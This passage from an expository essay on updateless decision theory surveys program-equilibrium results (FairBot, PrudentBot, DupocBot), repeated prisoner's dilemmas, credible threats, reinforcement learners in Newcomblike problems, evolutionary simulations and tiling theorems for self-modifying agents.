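| **PrudentBot** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Simulating program** | Usually defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the simulating program will too, since that program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, both therefore cooperate. The simulating program cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, so PrudentBot needs a small adjustment to accept opponents that nearly always defect against a constant defector.

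Other programs that seem just as reasonable cooperate less well. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to work out matches between programs that search only for proofs up to length k. Their name for the bounded FairBot is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects.

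Two CupodBots defect against each other. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with cooperation and defection swapped. The programs prove that both will defect, and finding this proof makes them defect. A programmer who wants cooperation must therefore have the program look for proofs of cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues solve the open problem of what DupocBot and CupodBot do against each other, for a formal system that treats the names of the two acts symmetrically. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in such a system turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof about the opposite acts. The two programs must therefore act differently from each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates. This result holds for every k and shows that DupocBot can exploit a cooperative program.

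Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how long certain proofs must be. In one of them, DupocBot plays a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. The search fails, so the program cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove this within the length limit k, and a proof that no proof of length k exists may itself be longer than k. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If one does, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects.

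### Seeing only part of the other program

In practice, a player may be able to test the other's program without reading it, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such partial information can be useless. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that does whatever they like and looks the same to the other player. The equilibria in which players don't randomize over programs then have the same outcomes as those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Dai's two designers are in this position when their AIs can't read each other's code, because either designer could add an exception that the other would never see.

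To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues adapt eight programs to receive a signal that gives the probability of facing each of the eight. A program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, which measures its caution. Transparency runs from 0, where the signal gives no information about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent. In one set of calculations, programs that behave alike are more likely to be mistaken for each other, and in another, this is true of programs whose code looks alike. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

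| Caution α | Programs that behave alike | Programs with similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information, and those that insist on certainty cooperate fully only if they can identify the opponent exactly. Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With a caution of 0.8 and the first kind of signal, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation is possible at 0.48. These figures assume that the proofs required in the pairings Lean could not settle are too long to find. If those proofs are short enough, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but some of the more cautious programs also reach it in separate ranges at low transparency.

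In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program receives even less information, only a single number measuring how much the two programs differ. It uses that number to choose its act, or the probability of each act. Every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that ignore the number. If the number is always the same, there are no others.

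A simple case shows how informative the number must be. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the number is low and defects if it is high, and both programs see the same number. The number is low with probability s when the programs are the same, and with probability v when one player switches to a program that always defects. Two matching programs average 3s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 2s each, while the defector averages 5v + 1 × (1 − v) = 1 + 4v. A player therefore gains nothing by switching if s is at least twice v. At s = 0.9, this means the number must be low no more than 45% of the time when one player always defects.

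### Which program would an updateless agent submit?

A program in these games is a policy because it assigns an act to every piece of code it might read, so picking a program is the kind of choice that UDT 1.1 prescribes. Suppose a player's FairBot finds that the other program is certain to cooperate. Defecting now would earn 5 instead of 3. A CDT agent that was free to decide at this point would defect, so a FairBot that read the agent's code could not prove that the agent cooperates. A UDT 1.1 agent would keep to the cooperative policy if it judged in advance that others would respond to that policy, so other programs could cooperate with it.

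Filan remarks that the programs don't calculate expected utilities. Their programmers hard-coded rules such as "cooperate if you find a proof". The theorems show that these rules are good ones to submit, but not that an agent following UDT would arrive at them.

One proof-based program comes closer to UDT by reasoning about what follows from its own act. It cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies the other program's cooperation. Two copies of this program cooperate without needing Löb's theorem, because "if I cooperate, you cooperate" is trivially true when both programs are the same. But the program also cooperates with CooperateBot because it never checks whether defecting would be better, whereas a UDT agent compares the two acts and defects.

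Reasoning of this kind can also go badly wrong. Duclaux and colleagues examine a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's defection. Given a large enough limit on proof length, it defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, with which earlier researchers had said it would cooperate. If there were a proof that the program defects, then "if I cooperate, you defect" would have a proof too, because an implication with a false first half is true. The program would find that proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, this is enough to prove that it does defect, whoever its opponent is. An agent that used implications like this to work out the consequences of its acts could decide not to cooperate for no good reason.

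Even an agent that reasoned flawlessly would need to know what other programs to expect. Suppose its prior gives probability f to FairBot, c to CooperateBot and the rest to a program that always defects. The average payoffs are:

- Always defect: 1 + 4c
- FairBot: 1 + 2f + 2c
- PrudentBot: 1 + 2f + 4c

PrudentBot is best if f and c are both above zero. If some of the constant defector's probability, z, goes instead to a program that cooperates with everyone except PrudentBot, FairBot gains 2z and PrudentBot gains nothing. FairBot is then better than PrudentBot if z is greater than c. Barasz and colleagues note that no program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X somebody could write one that cooperates with everyone but X.

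The prior is harder to specify when the other player is also choosing a program, because what each should submit depends on what they expect the other to submit. If both expect constant defection, or both expect the unequal arrangement in which one player gets 3.8 and the other 1.8, neither can gain by submitting something else. Two players who insist on different arrangements may get neither. UDT selects mutual cooperation for exact copies with the same input, because they are choosing one policy together, but it doesn't select any of these equilibria for agents with different designs.

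Evolution might select one equilibrium from several. In Duclaux and colleagues' set of eight programs, with full access to code, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures, in which programs became more common when they earned more than average. Every population ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs that each defect against one particular opponent and cooperate with everyone else, 97.5% of the populations still ended in full cooperation. An agent that submits a program only once has no such history to learn from, so it can expect cooperation on these grounds only if it believes that its opponents come from a population that evolved in this way.

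## Repeated games

Players who meet repeatedly can respond to each other's past moves, so they don't have to read each other's code. A policy for a repeated game assigns a move to every history of play that a player might observe. For ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a policy has 349,525 entries, with one for the first round, four for the second, 16 for the third, and so on. Most of these entries cover histories that will never occur, but they can still affect what the other player does.

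### Cooperation without an end date

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, with the payoffs used so far. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much to them as the same payoff now. This number, the discount factor, can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. One player follows a policy known as grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The other player can expect:

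- Always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Always defect: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.33.

Cooperation here does not require updateless reasoning. A CDT agent cooperates if the discount factor δ is high enough, because defecting today would cause the other player to defect tomorrow. The threat of defection is also credible, since a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too.

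Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, punishes less severely. A player can defect once for 5, get 0 in the next round by cooperating while tit for tat defects, and then return to mutual cooperation. Cooperating in both rounds is worth 3 + 3δ, so tit for tat deters a single defection only if δ is at least 2/3.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every δ, and patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs above the minimum each can secure. Learning about the other player doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers agents that update by Bayes' rule and whose priors give some probability to the other's actual policy. In its example, two such agents either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

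### Ten rounds with a known end

If both players know that the tenth round is the last, they should never cooperate, according to a standard argument. Their moves in round ten can't affect any later round, so both defect. Their moves in round nine therefore can't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round, so each player gets a total of 10. The Alignment Forum's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the argument for 100 rounds and notes that its conclusion is disputed.

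The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* analyzes a shorter case from David Hume. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbor's will be ripe tomorrow. Once the neighbor has helped with today's harvest, the first farmer gains nothing by returning the favor. The neighbor foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

Backward induction assumes that one player's final move has no bearing on the other's. Two copies of a UDT agent with the same history would reject this assumption and cooperate in round ten, as they would in a single game, so the argument fails at its first step. Two copies of a CDT agent would accept the assumption and get 10 each.

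The table gives the agent's total for three simple plans against different opponents.

| Opponent | Cooperate throughout | Defect only in the last round | Defect throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 32 | 14 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Defecting against a copy in the last round lowers the agent's payoff by 2, because the copy defects as well. Defecting against tit for tat in the last round raises it by 2, because tit for tat has no later round to respond in. A UDT agent that knows its opponent therefore cooperates with a copy to the end and defects against tit for tat in round ten. As in a single game, its choice depends on how the opponent's move is linked to its own, not on a preference for cooperation.

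Suppose the agent doesn't know which of these two opponents it faces, and gives probability k to a copy and 1 − k to tit for tat. Cooperating throughout is worth 30. Defecting at the end is worth 28k + 32(1 − k) = 32 − 4k, so cooperating is better if k is above 1/2. The agent learns nothing about k from nine rounds of mutual cooperation, because both opponents would have played them identically.

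Other histories can be more informative. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two identical agents that don't know they are identical. They play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of zero, so neither cares about later rounds. Each assigns prior probability α to the other having the same policy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same population. Every time their moves match, each agent raises its probability that the other is a copy. The agents defect at first, then cooperate forever once each thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

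For example, let α be 0.1, and suppose the share of policies that would have defected in every round so far halves with each of the first few rounds. After three mutual defections, the probability of a copy is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8), or 47%. After four it is 64%, so cooperation begins in round five. If a fifth of the policies would always defect against a defector, cooperation never begins unless α is above 1/6. These agents update on the history and treat their own moves as evidence, so they resemble EDT agents more than UDT agents.

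### Punishments that cost the punisher

Grim trigger's threat is credible because defecting is the best response to a player who is going to defect. Some other threats would hurt the player who carried them out. Suppose a thief can steal $100 from a shopkeeper. Suing would cost the thief more than the theft was worth, but it would recover nothing and cost the shopkeeper another $200, raising the shopkeeper's total loss to $300.

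In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a standard that rules out threats like this. A set of policies is a *subgame perfect* equilibrium if each player's policy is a best response to the others' from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Suing isn't a best response once the theft has happened, so a thief who expects the shopkeeper to meet this standard will steal.

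UDT 1.1 evaluates the whole policy and allows the threat to sue if the threat deters enough thefts. Let a be the probability of a theft if the shopkeeper's policy is to sue, and b the probability if it is to let thieves go. The first policy loses $300 × a on average and the second loses $100 × b, so suing is the better policy only if a is less than a third of b.

| Thieves | a | b | Policy of suing | Policy of letting go |
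|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecast the policy correctly | 0 | 1 | $0 | −$100 |
| One in five steals regardless | 0.2 | 1 | −$60 | −$100 |
| Half steal regardless | 0.5 | 1 | −$150 | −$100 |
| All assume nobody will sue | 1 | 1 | −$300 | −$100 |

The shopkeeper never has to sue in the first row, but in the last row the threat deters nobody and the shopkeeper pays to sue every time. If thieves forecast either policy with the same accuracy and act on their forecasts, suing is the better policy when their forecasts are right more than 75% of the time.

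The second row is harder to accept because the shopkeeper sues only people whom the threat failed to deter. A UDT agent would still sue them if it couldn't tell them apart from thieves who respond to forecasts. If it could, it would sue only thieves who respond to forecasts, which would reduce the average loss from $60 to $20 but give thieves a reason to look undeterrable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when ignoring it would pay better. It considers conditional strategies more plausible as designs for agents than as intentions formed during a game, an approach it attributes to the philosopher Peter Danielson. A shopkeeper who is free to reconsider may be unable to make a credible threat to sue whatever the cost, but a program that will do so can make that threat to anyone who reads its code. UDT is meant to give an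 agent the same reliability without removing its freedom to choose. Whether the threat deters anyone still depends on what others can find out about the agent.

### Meeting Omega again and again

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the agent never deals with Omega again. An agent that plays the game ten times may have two reasons to pay, which we can separate by changing how Omega decides whom to reward.

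First, suppose that after tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 unless it has refused to pay in an earlier round. A CDT agent that has just seen heads compares the $100 with the future rewards it would lose by refusing. Even with only one round left after this one, a record with no refusals is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000, so the agent pays. It refuses only in the tenth and last round, when its record no longer matters. Its expected total is 9 × $4,950 + $5,000 = $49,550. A UDT agent does the same, because no reward depends on its answer in the last round.

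Now suppose Omega ignores the record and analyzes the agent's program before each toss, forecasting what it would do if that toss landed heads. Leaving aside the chance that it is in a simulation, a CDT agent refuses in the last round, as it would in a single game. Paying in round nine wouldn't change Omega's forecast for round ten, so the agent refuses in round nine too, and by backward induction it refuses in every round and gets nothing. A UDT agent pays whenever the coin lands heads, including in round ten, and expects 10 × $4,950 = $49,500.

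| Agent | Omega uses the record | Omega analyzes the program |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays except in round ten, $49,550 | Never pays, $0 |
| UDT | Pays except in round ten, $49,550 | Always pays, $49,500 |

Repetition makes paying feel more reasonable. Against the Omega that analyzes programs, an agent that always pays ends up behind only if all ten tosses land heads, a probability of 1 in 1,024. But in round ten, an updateful agent keeps its earlier winnings whether or not it pays, so they give it no reason to pay, and the only remaining reason is the updateless one.

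*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) compares being predicted to having a reputation. In ordinary game theory, what a player does now can affect only its future reputation. If others can partly see how it makes decisions, what it plans to do also affects how they treat it in the present round. The comparison can mislead, because an agent can damage its reputation only by actually refusing to pay, whereas an accurate predictor will withhold the reward from an agent that *would* refuse, even if nobody has ever asked it to pay.

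### What reinforcement learners learn

The agents so far have known the rules of their games and calculated what to do. A reinforcement learner instead tries actions and learns from the rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) show in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that, when rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action, it often fails to learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even after many rounds.

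If a self-driving car in a trial chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, and careful days have fewer accidents. But once people know that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of them more often. The trial's results are therefore misleading about the effects of a policy of careful driving.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly favor the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p. The opaque box holds 10 when full, and the other box always holds 5.

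| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under any policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and the learner's average reward falls from 10 toward 5. This result depends on the predictor responding to the policy. If it instead forecast each choice with a fixed accuracy, the problem would be an ordinary learning task, and with an accurate enough predictor the learner would find that one-boxing was followed by larger rewards.

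By the general theorem, a value-based learner that keeps exploring enough to estimate every action's value correctly can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one it has no reason to deviate from. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring early could settle on one-boxing, but only because it no longer tests taking both boxes.

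A ratifiable policy may still be a poor one. In one game, a learner faces an opponent who draws its actions from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing b is ratifiable, so a learner can get stuck choosing b, as the agent with the red and green buttons could get stuck.

Some learners never converge on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveler chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveler. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't follow this policy, so it never converges. A learner that randomizes more smoothly can succeed in a similar problem if it reduces its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions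 in which that kind of learner almost surely fails to converge, although a ratifiable policy exists.

Bell and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10, against an opponent that chooses its moves with the same probabilities as the learner. The learners kept switching between actions. For the kind that usually takes the best-looking action, each cycle lasted longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind ever settles down in this game, but haven't proved it.

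In principle, a learner could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies, which UDT 1.1 calculates. Bell and colleagues noted that researchers had begun to build such learners for other tasks, but didn't know how practical the approach would be here. They also left open how learners that adjust their policies directly would behave.

Later work has not closed the gap. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose testing learners in environments that simulate them and respond to what they would do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) shows that minimizing regret, a common standard for judging learners, can favor a worse policy. Regret is the amount by which another action would have done better. In one version of Newcomb's problem, minimizing it requires the policy with the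 lowest actual reward, an average of 1/4 when 3/4 was available. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares policies by their worst-case value. It takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, but they gave it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

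### Decision theories under selection

Evolution can favor a policy without any individual learning it. Topper simulated populations in which agents with different decision theories reproduced according to their payoffs. He used FDT, which recommends the same choices as UDT in the two games described here that involve predictors or copies.

In the first game, 10,000 agents played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against random partners, 100 times per generation. Each player scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and a lone cooperator 1. A third of the agents always defected, as CDT agents would, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before playing, each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was correct 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. After each generation, Topper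 replaced 1% of the population in a way that favored high scorers, and gave 0.1% a new type at random.

In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8 per game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT agents went on to dominate the population. When signals were right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents, but an accuracy of around 65% was enough for them to take over eventually. They could also displace a large majority of defectors, but only with mutation. Without it, defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

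Topper also had 3,000 CDT and FDT agents play the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT agents took over within 100 generations. With these prizes, leaving the smaller one earns more on average if the predictor's accuracy is above about 53%. FDT quickly dominated in three of six further runs with random prizes and accuracies. When the predictor is too inaccurate for the prizes, FDT agents also take both boxes, and the two types do equally well.

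Topper hoped to settle the dispute over the transparent boxes empirically. But the two sides already agree on the payoffs, and selection favors agents that do well by the ex ante standard, which Schwarz rejects. A critic can therefore accept the result without accepting that one-boxing is rational.

In a third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average guess. When the population starts with equal numbers of CDT agents, FDT agents and random guessers, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This is a weak test of CDT because Topper's CDT agents ignore the other CDT agents when predicting the average, which he concedes makes their behavior rather shallow.

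The result for the prisoner's dilemma also depends on which types compete. Topper concludes that other types can't invade a population of FDT agents, but he didn't include an agent that gives off the same signals as an FDT agent and always defects. In a population of only FDT agents, each averages 6.7 because they sometimes misread one another. The impostor would get 10 in the 90% of games where its partner took it for an FDT agent and 4 in the rest, for an average of 9.4. It would spread for the same reason that each of Dai's two designers gains by adding an exception the other can't see.

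## Whether the agent keeps its commitments

The policies that do best in these games require an agent to pay, sue or cooperate when it could gain by doing something else. An updateless agent is supposed to follow through even if no contract binds it and its program hasn't been rewritten. Defenders of UDT consider this an advantage, because such an agent never wishes that it reasoned differently. Critics think the agent wastes money, and in one example gives up its life, to honor commitments it never made.

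### Keeping plans and wanting a different program

An agent is dynamically consistent if it keeps to its earlier plans. It is self-endorsing if it does not want to rewrite its own decision procedure, and it can bind itself if it can settle now what it will do later. Dynamic consistency is easy to confuse with the other two properties, but an agent can have any one of the three without the others.

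Suppose someone is deciding whether to go to a party. She values going and having one drink at 2, staying home at 1, and going and having five drinks at 0. But she knows that after one drink she will want four more. If she ignores this, she plans to have one drink and ends up having five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* discusses many such cases, in which a series of decisions serves a person's larger concerns very badly.

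Philosophers describe two ways to avoid breaking the plan. A *sophisticated* chooser considers only plans that she will carry out, so she stays home and gets 1. A *resolute* chooser goes to the party, stops after one drink because that was her plan, and gets 2. Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice, and Gauthier defended a similar view. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. If rational agents can be resolute, she suggests, they may need contracts and similar devices only to make up for lapses in rationality.

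Sophisticated and resolute choosers are both dynamically consistent. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, favors a third policy, "wise choice", which drops the sophisticated chooser's assumption that one can judge later choices separately from what came before.

Sophistication can hurt an agent when someone else is predicting what it will do. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a sophisticated CDT agent knows that it would not pay once it was in the city, so it never plans to pay. The driver almost always predicts this and leaves it in the desert. The agent keeps every plan it makes, but before meeting the driver it would have strongly preferred to become an agent that pays. An agent can therefore be consistent and still want to change how it makes decisions.

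A resolute agent that had a chance to plan ahead would pay the driver. UDT also covers plans that the agent never made. A UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging even if it first hears of the problem after the coin has landed and so has no earlier plan to keep.

### The argument for updatelessness

The case for acting this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before observing anything, an agent would want to bind itself to the policy that is best by its prior.
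2. A sound theory of rational choice does not advise an agent to replace it with a different theory.
3. An agent should therefore do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever did so.

The first premise is less trivial than it looks. An agent that judges by its prior will prefer whatever policy is best by that prior, but there may have been no time when it was in a position to do so. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives an example, aimed at FDT, of a man who is wondering whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, though he would rather live miserably than not exist. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and used the same theory to decide.

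Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life with children is worth 2, and never existing is worth 0. His father's choice matches his own with probability c. Under a prior that leaves open whether he will exist, a policy of having children is worth 2c and a policy of not having them is worth 10 × (1 − c). Having children is better if c is above 5/6. But he has existed for as long as he has had beliefs, and he would never have wanted to bind himself to that policy.

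A similar gap appears when an agent can rewrite its program. A CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday will make itself take one box against any predictor that examines it from then on. But it has no reason to do the same for a predictor that examined it on Sunday, because the rewrite comes too late to affect that prediction. The rewritten agent may never want to change itself again, but it does not follow UDT, which treats earlier and later predictors alike. So an agent's wish to bind itself supports updatelessness only about events that haven't happened yet.

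The second premise treats self-endorsement as a condition of rationality. Demski and colleagues say that a theory which recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent, and that CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher William MacAskill rejects this test in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method a person uses to choose. For example, some people would do less good if they believed in utilitarianism and tried to apply it. That would be a reason for them not to think about the theory, but it would not show that the theory is false.

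The second premise also needs a restriction, because somebody could punish the followers of any theory. Schwarz imagines a world in which FDT agents get bad options and CDT agents get good ones, where an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Defenders therefore limit the premise to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what agents do or would do and not on how they think. Schwarz and MacAskill both object that nobody has defined fairness without assuming what it is meant to support.

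Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the idea is precise for games in which one player moves at several points, sometimes without knowing which point they are at. In these games, the best policy according to the prior is well defined, and nobody can state an unfair problem in those terms. He also argued that the rival theories are in a different position, because a CDT or EDT agent that could choose its procedure for later problems would often choose FDT, while an FDT agent would keep its own.

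But self-endorsement is at most a minimum requirement for rationality. An agent that doesn't care what happens never wants to rewrite itself, though that doesn't make it rational.

### Proving that an agent would leave itself alone

A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, so that it repeats over time like the tiles on a floor. Early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for these agents because they cannot in general prove that whatever their successors prove is true. In 2013, Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues built on this observation to prove what they believed were the first tiling theorems for UDT, which they present as mathematical sketches.

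In this model, some actions are self-modifying, which means they force the agent to respond in particular ways to particular observations. Each has a counterpart that looks identical from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. To find a policy's *effective policy*, one replaces every self-modifying action with its counterpart and writes the forced responses directly into the policy.

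For example, suppose a hitchhiker would normally keep its money in the city, but its policy in the desert is to rewire itself so that it will pay. Its effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself in the desert and then pay in the city.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes what Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness: two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This would not hold if the driver rescued only hitchhikers with fresh solder on their circuits. The proof is short:

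1. Take any policy π that includes a self-modifying action.
2. Its effective policy, eff(π), includes none. Since there is nothing left to replace, the effective policy of eff(π) is eff(π) itself.
3. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. So for every policy with self-modification there is one without it that is just as good, and a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

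The theorem allows ties between rewriting itself and staying unchanged, so the agent could have a reason to rewrite itself if doing so saved even a little computing time. Policy Fairness excludes such savings by making utility depend only on outward behavior.

Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying" because the agent settles everything in one calculation, so there is no later decision for it to trust. Real agents have to do new thinking when they reach a new situation, and their earlier selves cannot know what they will decide. A useful theorem should show that the earlier self can trust the later one anyway. Demski and colleagues follow Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in calling this requirement the Vingean Principle.

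UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect because it considers one response at a time, but it sometimes has a good reason to rewrite itself. In the game with the red and green buttons, an agent that expects its other self to press red can get stuck pressing red. If it could press green and also rewrite itself to press green the other time, it would do so because it would expect $10.

The theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each response in that policy must also be at least as good when judged on its own. The button game violates this because pressing green twice is the better policy, but a single press of green looks worse than a press of red.

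Suppose that a UDT 1.0 agent strictly preferred some self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is just as good as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the action's harmless counterpart looks at least as good as the action itself, which contradicts the supposition. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this proof too, since the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it considers its own decisions good.

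Their third theorem gets closer to the kind of trust they want. It limits each self-modifying action to changing one other response, and the agent knows that it will choose that response by UDT 1.0 without knowing what the response will be. The proof compares rewiring with leaving the other response to the normal procedure:

- Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire when the other response is already the forced one.
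- This cannot be worth more than the best possible pair of responses.
- The agent expects its normal procedure to do at least as well as the best pair, so it gains nothing by rewiring.

The last step depends on a strong assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, where "argmax" means the option that maximizes a quantity. The agent must know or overestimate the value of its later choice before it knows what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent with limited computing time would have no basis for such confidence.

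*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 paper, tries to remove this requirement. If the agent's expectation falls short of the best pair's value by ε, the proof still works, but the agent may prefer rewiring by up to ε. The paper then considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from its rewards. The average shortfall over all rounds so far tends to zero. Large errors may still occur, but in an ever smaller share of the rounds.

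To get this result, the paper at first has to assume that the agent's response to one observation gives it no evidence about its response to another. In the paper's example, one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other response, and a second is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better either way. But if the agent expects the first action to go with the unfavorable response and the second with the favorable one, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and chooses the second. This example has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Dai designed UDT for correlated choices, so the assumption excludes some of the cases where a theorem would be most useful.

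The paper offers two ways to do without it. The agent can restrict itself to situations where it can check that its choice is best whatever its other response is, though this may exclude the best policy. Or it can commit to trying every combination of responses forever, but less and less often, which an agent that faces a choice only once cannot do. Both versions still limit each modification to a single response and require the modified agent to keep the same system of beliefs.

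### Good dispositions and bad acts

Even a theorem without these limitations would not show that a UDT agent acts rationally. Most decision theorists already accept that being irrational can be beneficial, and they think the argument for UDT rests on confusing a disposition worth having with an act worth performing.

Schwarz argues this with a case of blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer could ruin you by revealing something you have done, but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. Someone firmly disposed to refuse would probably not have received the demand. But you have received it, and, as Schwarz puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He thinks you would be insane to accept ruin to save a dollar.

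On this view, the disposition to refuse can still be valuable. If somebody offered a large prize for believing that the earth is flat, the belief would be worth having, but the prize would not be evidence for it. Similarly, the benefits of being known to refuse may be a good reason to become a person who refuses, without being a reason to refuse now. Schwarz admits that he cannot prove this to an opponent from premises they both accept.

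Schwarz also thinks designers can get most of the benefits of commitment by changing what an agent cares about. A proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay. One who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The shopkeeper who loses another $200 by suing a thief will sue willingly if revenge is worth more than $200 to him. But he will also sue when thieves don't know his policy and so aren't deterred by it, whereas a UDT agent would then let them go. A CDT agent with these feelings would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though Schwarz thinks such problems hardly ever arise in worlds like ours.

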